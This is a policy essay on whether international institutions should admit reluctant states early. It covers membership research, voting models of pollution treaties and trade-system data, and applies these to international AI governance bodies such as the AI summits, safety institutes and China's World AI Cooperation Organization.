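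Much of this depends on how organizations choose their members. In *The forces of attraction*, Davis and Pratt (2020) tested the idea that states admit their friends rather than screen for compliance. They studied 231 economic organizations from 1949 to 2014, leaving out those that any state could join.

A state was about six percentage points more likely to belong to an organization, 41 percent against 35, when the share of members allied with it was larger by a typical amount. An alliance with the organization's largest economy made membership twelve points more likely. Davis and Pratt also found that 68 states that had suddenly gained or lost at least ten allies tended to join organizations with their new allies. Security ties explained about 44 percent of membership decisions and trade ties the other 56 percent. When ties were measured to the leading member instead of the average member,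 the share for security rose to 56 percent.

*Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025), a summary of Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs*, concludes that alignment predicts membership better than economic policy or the quality of government does. The 2020 study supports this less directly than it could have, because it compared alliances with trade rather than with a measure of whether each applicant met the organization's standards. But the examples are persuasive. The United States encouraged other countries to let Japan into the postwar trade system while Japan kept substantial trade barriers, and Turkey became a founding member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich economies, in 1961.

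Davis and Pratt point out that if entry standards often fail to screen for compliance, screening cannot explain all of the good conduct among members. This strengthens the case that institutions change behavior. But their work also weakens the evidence from UN votes, because similar voting, one of their measures of friendship, predicts who belongs to an organization. Bearce and Bondanella treat similar voting as a result of belonging. Both could be true, but it is hard to tell from a correlation between voting and membership how much each effect contributes.

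Publishing a standard also doesn't guarantee that members will apply it. Most organizations admit applicants by a vote of existing members, and few require a standard review of the applicant's record. Alliances mattered somewhat less to admission where a supermajority or every member had to agree, and least in environmental organizations, which have fewer benefits to give friendly states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires unanimity, yet it admitted China just after China had signed the Chashma contract.

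Low-bar entry is therefore fairly common, but it usually benefits friends of the existing members. Davis writes that allies get in sooner and on easier terms, while rivals face more conditions and longer delays. The statistical averages probably reflect the results of leniency toward friends more than what would happen if organizations were equally lenient with a rival.

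## What it costs to admit reluctant states early

A state that joins an international institution usually gains a say in its rules. If it wants weaker rules than the founders do, admitting it early can weaken the rules for everyone, whether or not membership later changes what that state wants. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) modeled this problem in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They noted that scholars had written a good deal about why states want to cooperate, but much less about which states an institution should admit first, by what standard and how quickly.

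Downs and colleagues recommend sequential admission, which means starting with the most willing states and adding others as their preferences move closer to those of existing members. They expect a large institution that started small to be deeper, meaning that it demands more of its members, than one that started with almost every state.

### Nine states and one limit

In the model, each state has an ideal point, the level of common policy it most prefers. Members vote on one level that applies to all of them. Downs and colleagues assume that a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, but a simple majority is easier to follow. Under majority rule, the median member decides, because equal numbers of members want stricter and looser levels, and neither side can win without the median member's vote.

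Suppose nine states around a sea want to limit pollution, and the limit is whatever the median member wants. Three founders want limits of 10, 20 and 30, where lower numbers are stricter. Six candidates want 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The founders alone would set the limit at 20. If they admitted all six candidates at once, the limit would be 70, far looser than any founder wants. If they admitted only the two most willing candidates, the limit would be 30.

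A limit of 70 could still be good for the sea, since it restrains states that would otherwise pollute more. That depends largely on whether the founders pollute more once the rules let them. The table assumes that each state outside the treaty pollutes at its ideal point.

| Members | Limit | Total pollution if stricter members keep to their own ideal | Total pollution if every member moves to the limit |
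|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | None | 570 | 570 |
| Founders | 20 | 560 | 570 |
| Founders and the two most willing candidates | 30 | 500 | 530 |
| All nine | 70 | 470 | 630 |

If the founders keep polluting as little as before, the broadest treaty gives the cleanest sea. If they start polluting up to the common limit, perhaps because their industries demand the same terms as foreign competitors, the broadest treaty is worse than no treaty. Early admission is therefore much more dangerous when all members must follow one policy than when they agree on a minimum standard that any may exceed.

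Willing states sometimes have to relax their commitments. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, recalls that when the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken. The United States retaliated, and the dispute became known as the Chicken War.

The last column of the table also shows why founders in the model admit a state only when it brings an immediate benefit. Admitting the two most willing candidates cuts their pollution by 70 and raises the founders' by 30, a net cut of 40. Admitting the other four would cut their pollution by 100 but raise that of the five existing members by 200. The founders have no reason to accept that loss in the hope of a later improvement, because membership cannot bring one about in the model.

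### Votes and vetoes

A two-thirds rule slows the drift toward weaker limits. Suppose the founders have already set the limit at 20. With five members, a change needs four votes and only three members want a looser limit, so it stays at 20. With all nine, a change needs six votes, which the six candidates have, and they would loosen the limit to at least 60. A strict limit adopted early can survive some expansion, but not the admission of all six candidates before any of their preferences have changed.

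The founders could also admit members without votes. The limit would then stay at 20 however many states joined, and if all nine obeyed it, total pollution would fall to 180 or less. But a state that wants 110 is unlikely to sign a treaty that limits it to 20 and gives it no vote. The founders might instead let such states attend meetings without accepting the limit. In the model, this leaves the founders almost no worse off, and the newcomers' officials still get the contact that might persuade them. But that contact may be less persuasive than it would be if the newcomers could vote, because members who do not need a state's agreement have less reason to argue with it patiently.

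Consensus gives every member a veto whose effect depends on the existing rules. If the limit is 20 before the candidates enter, the founders can keep it there. But if all nine states start without a limit, the least willing can block anything stricter than 110, a limit that would restrain nobody. And if the founders later learn that 20 is too lax, any newcomer can stop them from tightening it. China used consensus this way in the ASEAN Regional Forum to weaken the language on resolving conflicts.

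Johnston thinks the consensus rule favors persuasion, but it also gives the most power to new members who haven't been persuaded, which is a difficulty for supporters of early admission.

### How fast states change inside and outside

Candidates in the model can come to want stricter limits. Suppose all nine states are members and each candidate closes half the distance between its ideal point and 20. The state that wanted 70 now wants 45 and is still the median member, so the limit is 45, which is looser than any founder wants. The limit returns to 30 only when the candidates have closed 80 percent of the distance. The founders could have had a limit of 30 from the start by admitting only two candidates.

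Membership does not cause this improvement, which might come from an election, growing wealth or new evidence that pollution does harm. A state outside the treaty would improve just as quickly, so the founders lose nothing by waiting.

In 2000 Downs and Barsoom, with Kyle Danish, extended the argument to what they called transformational regimes, which bring committed and doubtful states together and try to instill norms in the doubtful ones. They would rather begin with the committed states and require a supermajority for decisions, so that those states' preferences still prevail as the institution grows. Johnston summarizes their case in his chapter for Ikenberry and Mastanduno.

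Johnston replies that this advice assumes social interaction does not change preferences. He is not sure whether the critics assume this because they have evidence for it or only because preferences are hard to observe. If interaction can change preferences, an institution that looks badly designed for states tempted to cheat may suit those states after all. He adds that China's specialists on the ASEAN forum could hardly have reached their views on multilateral security without taking part in the forum.

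Johnston is right that the model assumes away the effect he is looking for. But to justify admitting states early, founders need to know how much faster preferences change inside an institution than outside it, not just that members improve.

Suppose candidates close 5 percent of their remaining distance to 20 each year as outsiders and 10 percent as members. If the founders admit all six at once, the limit starts at 70 and falls to about 37 after ten years. If they wait ten years and then admit everyone, the limit is about 50. Early admission makes the limit 13 points stricter after ten years, but during those years the founders have a looser limit than the 20 they could have set for themselves. If candidates also close 10 percent a year as outsiders, the limit after ten years is about 37 either way, so the founders gain nothing from a decade of weaker rules.

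Founders who believe in socialization could still admit states in stages. In this example, they could take in the two most willing candidates and keep the limit at 30. After sixteen years at 10 percent a year, both would want 30 or less. Five of the nine states would then favor a limit at least that strict, so the founders could admit the other four without loosening it, even if those four had not changed. The four might refuse to join on such terms, but they could no longer outvote the rest.

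Few studies have measured whether states behave differently inside an institution than they would outside it. The research on UN votes comes closest, and it found only a tiny difference. China adopted the Missile Technology Control Regime's control list without being admitted, so its written export rules might well have improved without membership. Johnston had no comparable group of outsiders to compare with the Chinese diplomats he studied.

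### Evidence from Europe and the environment

Downs and colleagues looked for signs of sequential admission in the history of the EU and twenty environmental agreements. According to *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008), the evidence suggests that gradual growth explains the depth of the EU and of some of the environmental institutions.

The European Community began with six countries, partly because other West European governments did not want to integrate their economies as far. Including those governments would probably have meant a weaker treaty. Governments later acted as if they believed that wider membership would limit integration. Britain, which wanted a looser union, traditionally favored admitting more members, while France and Germany were wary of expansion before they had completed the monetary union.

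The EU nevertheless kept deepening as it grew. That fits sequential admission, since a committed core wrote the early rules and newcomers had to accept them. But the EU also had a large market and could demand reforms in return for entry, so an institution with less to offer could follow the same sequence and get much less from it. Gilligan cites political scientist Robert Pahre's further explanation that each new member contributes to a shared good, so a larger group can provide more of it.

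The environmental agreements are harder to interpret. A treaty among a few neighbors about one river may start with few members because the problem is small, and require deep cooperation because the neighbors know exactly what they want from one another. The order of admission would then have little to do with the treaty's success. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, report that the few studies comparing institutions at their founding have found little support for the idea that those with more members demand less of them.

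### When members can have different obligations

Gilligan thinks the conflict between depth and breadth comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. Many treaties do not require this. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, set different emission levels for different countries. Suppose two states near a polluted lake are willing to make deep cuts and a third is not. Weakening their own promises would not help the two bring in the third, because it wants permission to pollute more itself.

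In Gilligan's model, each state wants its own pollution at a certain level and everyone else's at zero. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. The proposal has to give every other state at least as much as it could expect from refusing and bargaining further. It also has to deter cheating, which the other members would punish by polluting freely for a time.

In Gilligan's example of five states, four would each emit 1 unit if left alone, and the fifth, more reluctant state would emit 2.

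| | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three willing states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| The reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Admitting the reluctant state makes the other members cut more pollution. They value its one-third cut so much that the proposer can ask them for larger cuts in return and they will still be willing to sign. This is efficient but hardly fair, since three willing states cut their pollution by 89 percent and the most reluctant cuts its pollution by 33 percent.

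The reluctant state would do best outside the treaty, polluting at 2 and benefiting from everyone else's cuts. It joins only because, in the model, the treaty fails unless every invited state accepts. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties usually take effect without everyone, so a real state could often stay out and benefit anyway. The model shows that a reluctant state need not weaken the original bargain. But it includes no votes on new rules after signing, so it does not address the fear that such a state will later vote to weaken the rules.

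Some rules cannot vary much between members. A monetary union has one money supply, and governments argued over which countries belonged in Europe's. Export controls may be similar, because a buyer can go to the most lenient supplier if stricter ones refuse. If the Nuclear Suppliers Group had openly given China a looser rule for exports to Pakistan, the other members' restraint would have done little to keep reactors out of Pakistan.

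Stone and colleagues find that depth and breadth conflict even without voting. In their model, a leading state demands a level of effort and the others decide whether to join. A very powerful leader forms a small group that contributes a lot, while a weaker one forms a larger group that contributes less. This does not refute Gilligan, who traces the result of an earlier version of the model to the same assumption, that the leader demands the same share of national income from every member.

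Stone and colleagues also let members withhold the benefits of cooperation from states that do not contribute, though doing so hurts the members somewhat. This would remove the reluctant state's reason to stay outside, but it works only where exclusion is practical. For example, members can deny an outsider a trade concession but not the benefits of protecting the atmosphere.

### What happened as the trade system grew

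The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), let countries keep different tariffs. Gilligan uses it as an example of a broad agreement whose founders did not worry about losing depth. Twenty-three countries, about 60 percent of the market economies of the time, created it in 1947, and its members soon included some very protectionist countries, such as India.

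Bearce and colleagues asked whether the GATT and the WTO became less effective as they grew. They compared trade between two members with trade between other pairs of countries, using 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, each covering one country's imports from another in one year. They adjusted for lasting differences between pairs and for yearly changes in each country's overall trade. The table converts their main estimates into percentages.

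| Institution and approximate date | Members | Extra trade between two members |
|---|---|---|
| GATT, 1948 | 10 | 20 percent |
| GATT, 1964 | 60 | No clear effect |
| WTO, 1995 | 98 | 48 percent |
| WTO, 2005 | 148 | No clear effect |

Bearce and colleagues tried two other approaches, and the WTO's effect also declined in both. The GATT result is less certain. In the approach that kept pairs of countries with little or no trade, the GATT had no clear benefit at any size. In the other, its effect shrank as the GATT grew but never disappeared.

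They attribute the decline to the requirement for consensus. Governments agreed to limit tariffs but could not agree to ban the other trade barriers and cheap currencies that partly replaced tariffs. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. Losing countries complied fully with only about two rulings in five, and in nearly a third of cases they did not comply at all. The WTO ended this veto but kept consensus for new agreements, and the negotiations it opened in Doha in 2001 had effectively collapsed by the end of 2015.

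The trade system could still reach new agreements as its membership grew. It had roughly a hundred members when it completed the negotiations that created the WTO and extended the rules to services. But those negotiations took more than seven years, and the United States and the European Community had to use their economic power to force a conclusion.

Consensus is a plausible cause of the decline, but the statistics cannot separate its effect from that of other changes over time. Membership rose in almost every year, so anything else that gradually reduced the advantage of belonging would look like an effect of growing membership. For example, tariffs were very high after the Second World War and governments made the easiest cuts first, so later negotiations might have added less trade even if nobody new had joined.

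The study also counts members without measuring how willing they were. Later entrants generally had to accept stricter terms than earlier ones, so lenient admission probably doesn't explain the decline. If the need for consensus was responsible, keeping countries out until they qualified would not have solved the problem, because well-qualified members can also veto decisions. The United States, a founder of the system, repeatedly blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which needs three judges to hear a case and had only one by December 2019.

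## Who has been admitted to international AI bodies

International AI bodies are much weaker than the trade system or the nuclear export group. None inspects laboratories, and most ask governments only to attend meetings or sign a declaration. Most are also less than four years old, so it is too early to know whether their members' conduct will last.

| Body | How a state gets in | Members | What members take on | China |
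|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN membership | 193 | Discussion | In |
| AI summits | The host's invitation | 28 countries and the EU signed in 2023 | Non-binding declarations | In since 2023 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signing its agreement | 38 | Broad cooperation | Founder and host |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Agreement of the members | Ten at the start | Shared research | Not a founder |
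| G7 | Fixed membership | Seven countries | Voluntary reporting by companies | Out |
| Pax Silica | Joining a US-led declaration | 25 | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains | Out |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Invitation, for most outside states | Open to Europe and selected others | Binding rules, once in force | Out |

China belongs to the open international AI bodies but not to the selective ones. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. A body that lacks either country therefore misses a large part of the technology, however many other states join.

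### The United Nations and the summits

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and an independent scientific panel in August 2025. When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, all 193 member states had a seat and none had to qualify for it. By Johnston's criteria this is a poor setting for persuasion, since the group is very large and met for only two days. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

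The scientific panel is closer to what Johnston had in mind. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and have no benefits to divide. But they are independent experts, not officials who can carry new views back to a ministry. The co-chairs also refused to recommend policies because they thought that would politicize the evidence.

Before the Geneva session, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. In the pollution example, admitting all nine states at once let the median member set a loose limit. An AI agency that gave every government a vote from the start could also end up with loose limits, because its typical member might care more about getting AI than about restricting it.

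The host of an AI summit decides which countries to invite. Britain invited China to the first one, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The invitation caused considerable controversy, but the British government thought China's presence was critical, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). At the summit, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

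The older members' outlook soon changed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A year later in New Delhi, the American delegation promoted American chips and software (Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). A newcomer that had adopted the group's outlook at Bletchley would have disagreed with the United States, the group's most powerful member, fifteen months later.

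### Groups that choose their members

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce AI risks, often by testing advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit, and ten jurisdictions had launched one by February 2025. The United States was the first chair of the institutes' international network, which did not include China when it began.

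The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, has a process under which AI companies report how they manage risks, but the leaders' final texts from the June 2026 summit did not mention it. France involved five partner countries in the summit, and China was not among them. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had a working lunch with the leaders.

Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, started in December 2025 with seven countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement in favor of AI-driven growth. The Global Partnership on AI has 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. China is not a member. The partnership works from principles that the OECD adopted in 2019.

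The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only binding treaty among these. Eleven non-member countries and the EU helped draft it or were otherwise free to sign. Other non-member states can join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers formally invites them. The EU ratified it in May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date for its entry into force.

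These groups are selective, but they don't require members to have binding AI safety rules. They mostly bring together governments that already cooperate on other things, and Davis found that economic organizations choose members the same way. The United States leads several of these groups, yet its own federal rules are largely voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the order disclaims any power to require a license. The United States would be a laggard if an agency required binding safety rules for entry.

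So comparing the members of these groups with outsiders cannot reveal what screening for AI safety would achieve, because nobody has tried it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A Foreign Ministry official said at the time that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the organization should steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" but names no safety rule that a government must adopt before joining. WAICO appears to be a case of low-bar entry, this time with China setting the terms.

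Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Membership reached 38 by mid-August and then stopped growing. The Chinese government gave the same number on 9 November, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the state news agency, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

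China's legislature had ratified the agreement creating WAICO three days earlier, before any other signatory's legislature did. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) reports that Russia's government accepted it by 18 November. China was still working to get WAICO running in November, so the organization has had little time to influence anyone.

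Many governments attended the Shanghai conference where the WAICO treaty was signed but did not sign it. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African founders, and three of the eight countries that signed at the end of July are African. Experts at a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize said WAICO had no Western and few African members, but they were wrong about Africa.

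Some members belong to both camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and Georgia had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention before it signed the Chinese agreement. The US State Department drafted a letter warning its partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China and had not been sent about a month after WAICO's founding, according to TNW's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. For now, then, joining either side has few drawbacks for these states.

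### Whose norms would WAICO spread?

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that if membership socializes states, it can socialize them into China's norms as well as Western ones. He points out that institutions train officials, set technical standards and build lasting networks, which slowly changes what governments regard as normal. WAICO's members could then promote Chinese ideas in more influential forums. Caster worries most about the idea that each state is free to control its own digital sphere without answering to international human rights law.

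Channels for socialization do exist. WAICO's functions include harmonizing technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), and Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. China's own arms control staff learned their subject in a similar way, partly by being sent abroad, including to Geneva. But 1,000 places a year is not many for the whole developing world, and learning to use AI need not change anyone's view of how to govern it.

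Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, doubts that WAICO is mainly about norms. She sees it more as a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects norms to spread more through Chinese models and equipment than through documents. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government that builds its services on one may also adopt the model's built-in limits. Basu gives the example of a model that censors discussion of the right to protest wherever people use it.

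That would be influence without socialization, since the officials who bought the model would not have had to change their minds.

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had neither endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI nor backed its proposed institutions. The signings two months later made the second claim out of date, but they don't disprove the first, since countries may have joined for training and cheap technology. Even so, WAICO has fewer than half as many members as the looser UN group on AI capacity-building that China chairs with Zambia, which has about eighty, counting UN bodies.

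Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Joining WAICO would make members safer if it encouraged better testing, but not if it only helped these models to spread.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026, after a summit. Axios reported this in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, along with plans for a channel to discuss AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

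The talks have only two sides, the fewest possible, and neither can outvote the other. But Checkel found that people changed their minds in dull technical meetings that their governments mostly ignored, and neither government is likely to ignore these talks. The talks may still make each side more confident that the other will show restraint, even if neither changes what it wants.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

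In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event alongside the Paris summit. They described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. It is the best candidate so far for early socialization in AI, because its main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes and other bodies.

The association links existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Several of these organizations test models, but the association itself does not. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had begun with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Its website was only in English. Safety comes before development in its English name but after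 it in its Chinese name.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute took several years to develop. By the late 2010s, a few Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and in 2023 some of them signed international statements about the danger. After the Bletchley summit and the creation of the first safety institutes, experts with good connections both abroad and in the Chinese government began to want a Chinese institute. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute.

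Singer and colleagues call this a case of ideas spreading without formal international institutions. They have a point, since China built a counterpart to the institutes without belonging to their network, much as it copied the missile regime's control list from outside. But Britain had admitted China to an intergovernmental summit before any of this happened. The case is therefore evidence for inviting a doubtful state to talks, but much weaker evidence for giving one a vote.

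### Copying, status or conviction?

The association's form fits what Johnston calls mimicking. The launch document mentioned evaluation, research and standard-setting, roughly the three functions that Britain's institute had announced in 2023, though the association did no testing itself. Canada, France and India had already chosen to link existing organizations instead of founding a new one. But mimics, in Johnston's account, copy before working out the costs and benefits, whereas the Chinese experts seem to have spent months arguing over the form.

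Social influence is a better explanation. Foreigners could see a new institution with "safety" at the front of its name and a former vice foreign minister speaking for it, while Chinese developers had no new duty to have their models tested. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

Some of the experts seem sincerely worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. He said this in China, where it earned him less credit than it would have abroad. But the experts' sincerity is not evidence that foreigners persuaded them. Concern in China predates Bletchley, and the scientists who were already worried were the most likely to go to international meetings. The meetings may have given them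 more standing in Beijing without changing what they believed.

Domestic politics explains much of the rest. With a network, the government did not have to choose among the rival bidders and was free to put economic growth first. The members also gained political influence, so they now have a stake in the association's survival, just as the disarmament specialists had a stake in China's seat in Geneva.

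The concern seems to have reached China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency plans. Singer and colleagues suspect that the association's experts had some influence. The other obvious cause is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. Once Chinese laboratories were near the frontier, a dangerous model could appear in China first, so its leaders had a reason to worry regardless of what their experts had heard abroad.

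Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents but, unlike Checkel in Strasbourg, they did not follow the same officials over time. Their study therefore cannot distinguish people whom the meetings changed from people who were already convinced when they arrived.

### Company pledges

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would oblige them to act. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at the time, and two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the Paris summit. China's AI industry alliance, which the industry ministry guides, had released a set of domestic commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

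The domestic version brought in large companies that had not signed the international one. It would also suit a government that wanted to adopt an international idea while keeping control of the wording.

Singer and colleagues report which companies signed, but not whether they complied. Part of the promise made in Seoul is easy to check, since a company either has published a framework with thresholds or has not. It is much harder to establish whether the company would hold back a profitable model. The jailbreak studies that Blablová mentions are discouraging, but they measure how well safeguards work, and a company could publish the promised framework and still have weak safeguards.

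### Influence on law and on other states

The best evidence of an effect on Chinese rules concerns the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after the Bletchley summit. The report sorts dangers into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law and have led to work on tracking the risks. Chinese scientists advised on the report and helped to write it, so it is plausible that their participation influenced the law. But the speakers were anonymous, and a ministry could adopt the categories without sharing the concerns behind them.

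Evidence that China has influenced other governments is harder to find. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on testing models for weaknesses, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organizations. At the UN's AI for Good summit in July 2026, a Chinese state research academy that belongs to the association invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. The invitation shows that China makes proposals as well as copying others, but not that anyone has followed. Contact with Americans is difficult partly because the US government has put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist.

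Neither Singer and colleagues nor Tanner and colleagues report any evidence that these contacts changed American policy. That policy changed for domestic reasons. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order within hours of taking office in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States had helped invent these institutes and had chaired their network, but this did not keep its new government committed to their original purpose. The center still kept many of the institute's functions, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

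Some participants thought recent American actions and new frontier models might already be making Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk more seriously. Others expected them to wait for evidence of artificial general intelligence. In both accounts, Chinese officials would be reacting to what AI can do, which they could learn without joining an international body.

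## Whether AI laggards should be admitted early

If governments founded an agency to set minimum safety rules for the most capable AI models and check that members enforced them, few countries would be ready to join. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, used public information to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 30 percent of them, or seven at most, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, and the same was true of controls on what a deployed system may do. An entry test that covered either would exclude most of the countries assessed.

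The case for admitting the others now, in the hope that membership changes them, depends on five claims:

1. Taking part changes what a laggard's officials want.
2. Those officials change their country's policy.
3. This happens faster inside the agency than it would outside.
4. It happens before the harm that the agency exists to prevent.
5. The agency keeps its standards in the meantime.

The argument works only if all five claims are true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about one in six. The claims probably aren't independent, since an agency that changes minds quickly also has less time for its standards to slip, so the odds may be somewhat better. Even so, someone who finds each claim fairly likely has reason to doubt the argument as a whole. A government could reject the argument and still favor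 early admission for another reason, such as a chance to trade chips for inspections.

### Officials who already have views

In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, written before the Bletchley summit, Garfinkel and Heim reported on a workshop where several experts wanted Britain to invite China. These experts thought China's AI policy had a temporary "plasticity", and that China would more readily adopt rules it had helped to write. This is close to Johnston's reasoning about novices, and later events partly supported it. Singer and colleagues think including senior Chinese figures at Bletchley and in international statements made AI safety a legitimate policy goal in China, though one ranked below economic growth.

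By 2026 China already had experience regulating AI. It had begun regulating recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. In 2021, two years before any AI summit, an ethics document from its science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control. China also leads a rival organization. In 1980 its Foreign Ministry had no arms control division and few settled positions on the details of arms control, whereas a Chinese official joining an AI agency today would already have a doctrine to defend.

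Newcomers also need something definite to learn, and the likely founders disagree. The United States relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. The EU has binding rules, but in the summer of 2026 it postponed those for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues report. When France and India announced their safety institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. China's association, launched a month later, made catastrophic risk its main subject. On that question, contact might change the older members more than it changes China.

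Narrow technical work is more promising. Specialists could discuss, without reopening their governments' positions on sovereignty or export controls, how to test whether a model helps an amateur launch a cyberattack. A small group working on this for several years would resemble the committee in which Checkel saw people change their minds. However, its members would mostly change their minds about methods, which is useful but a long way from agreeing to hold back a profitable model.

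### Companies build the systems

The people who attend AI meetings for China may have better access to its leaders than the arms control diplomats had in the 1980s. Academics often carry policy ideas to the Communist Party's leadership, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who helped build the safety association, is an important outside adviser to China's cabinet. If a meeting persuaded someone in that position, they could take the new view to China's leaders fairly directly.

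Any socialization of a government would then have to reach its AI companies. When China's leaders accepted the test ban, they could order state laboratories to stop testing. To restrain AI developers, a government has to learn what private companies are doing and enforce rules against firms it counts on for growth. *Local detours on a narrow path* uses Chinese technology regulation, financial oversight and energy policy to show how such enforcement can fail. The essay replies to a treaty plan that relies on national AI regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". Such independence is hard to imagine in China, and the United States has not yet given any federal regulator the power to license frontier models.

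An agency could try to influence the companies directly. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) say that the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies, and they propose including the leading laboratories in the core talks, as observers if only states can be members. The UN's telecommunications agency has partly done this. In July 2026 it helped launch a commission of about 44 people that includes heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic.

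Company staff care about their peers' approval, so social influence could work on them as it does on diplomats. But Velasco and colleagues offer the point about safety teams as an observation, without evidence of what any team was able to change. A safety team returning from a summit must, like China's Foreign Ministry, win arguments against more powerful colleagues. Executives could also convince officials who know less about the technology that strict rules are impractical.

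### What happens outside

China built its counterpart to the AI safety institutes without belonging to their network, so contact may matter more than membership. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* reports that individual Chinese experts joined some sessions of the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Membership might still have produced more than this contact did.

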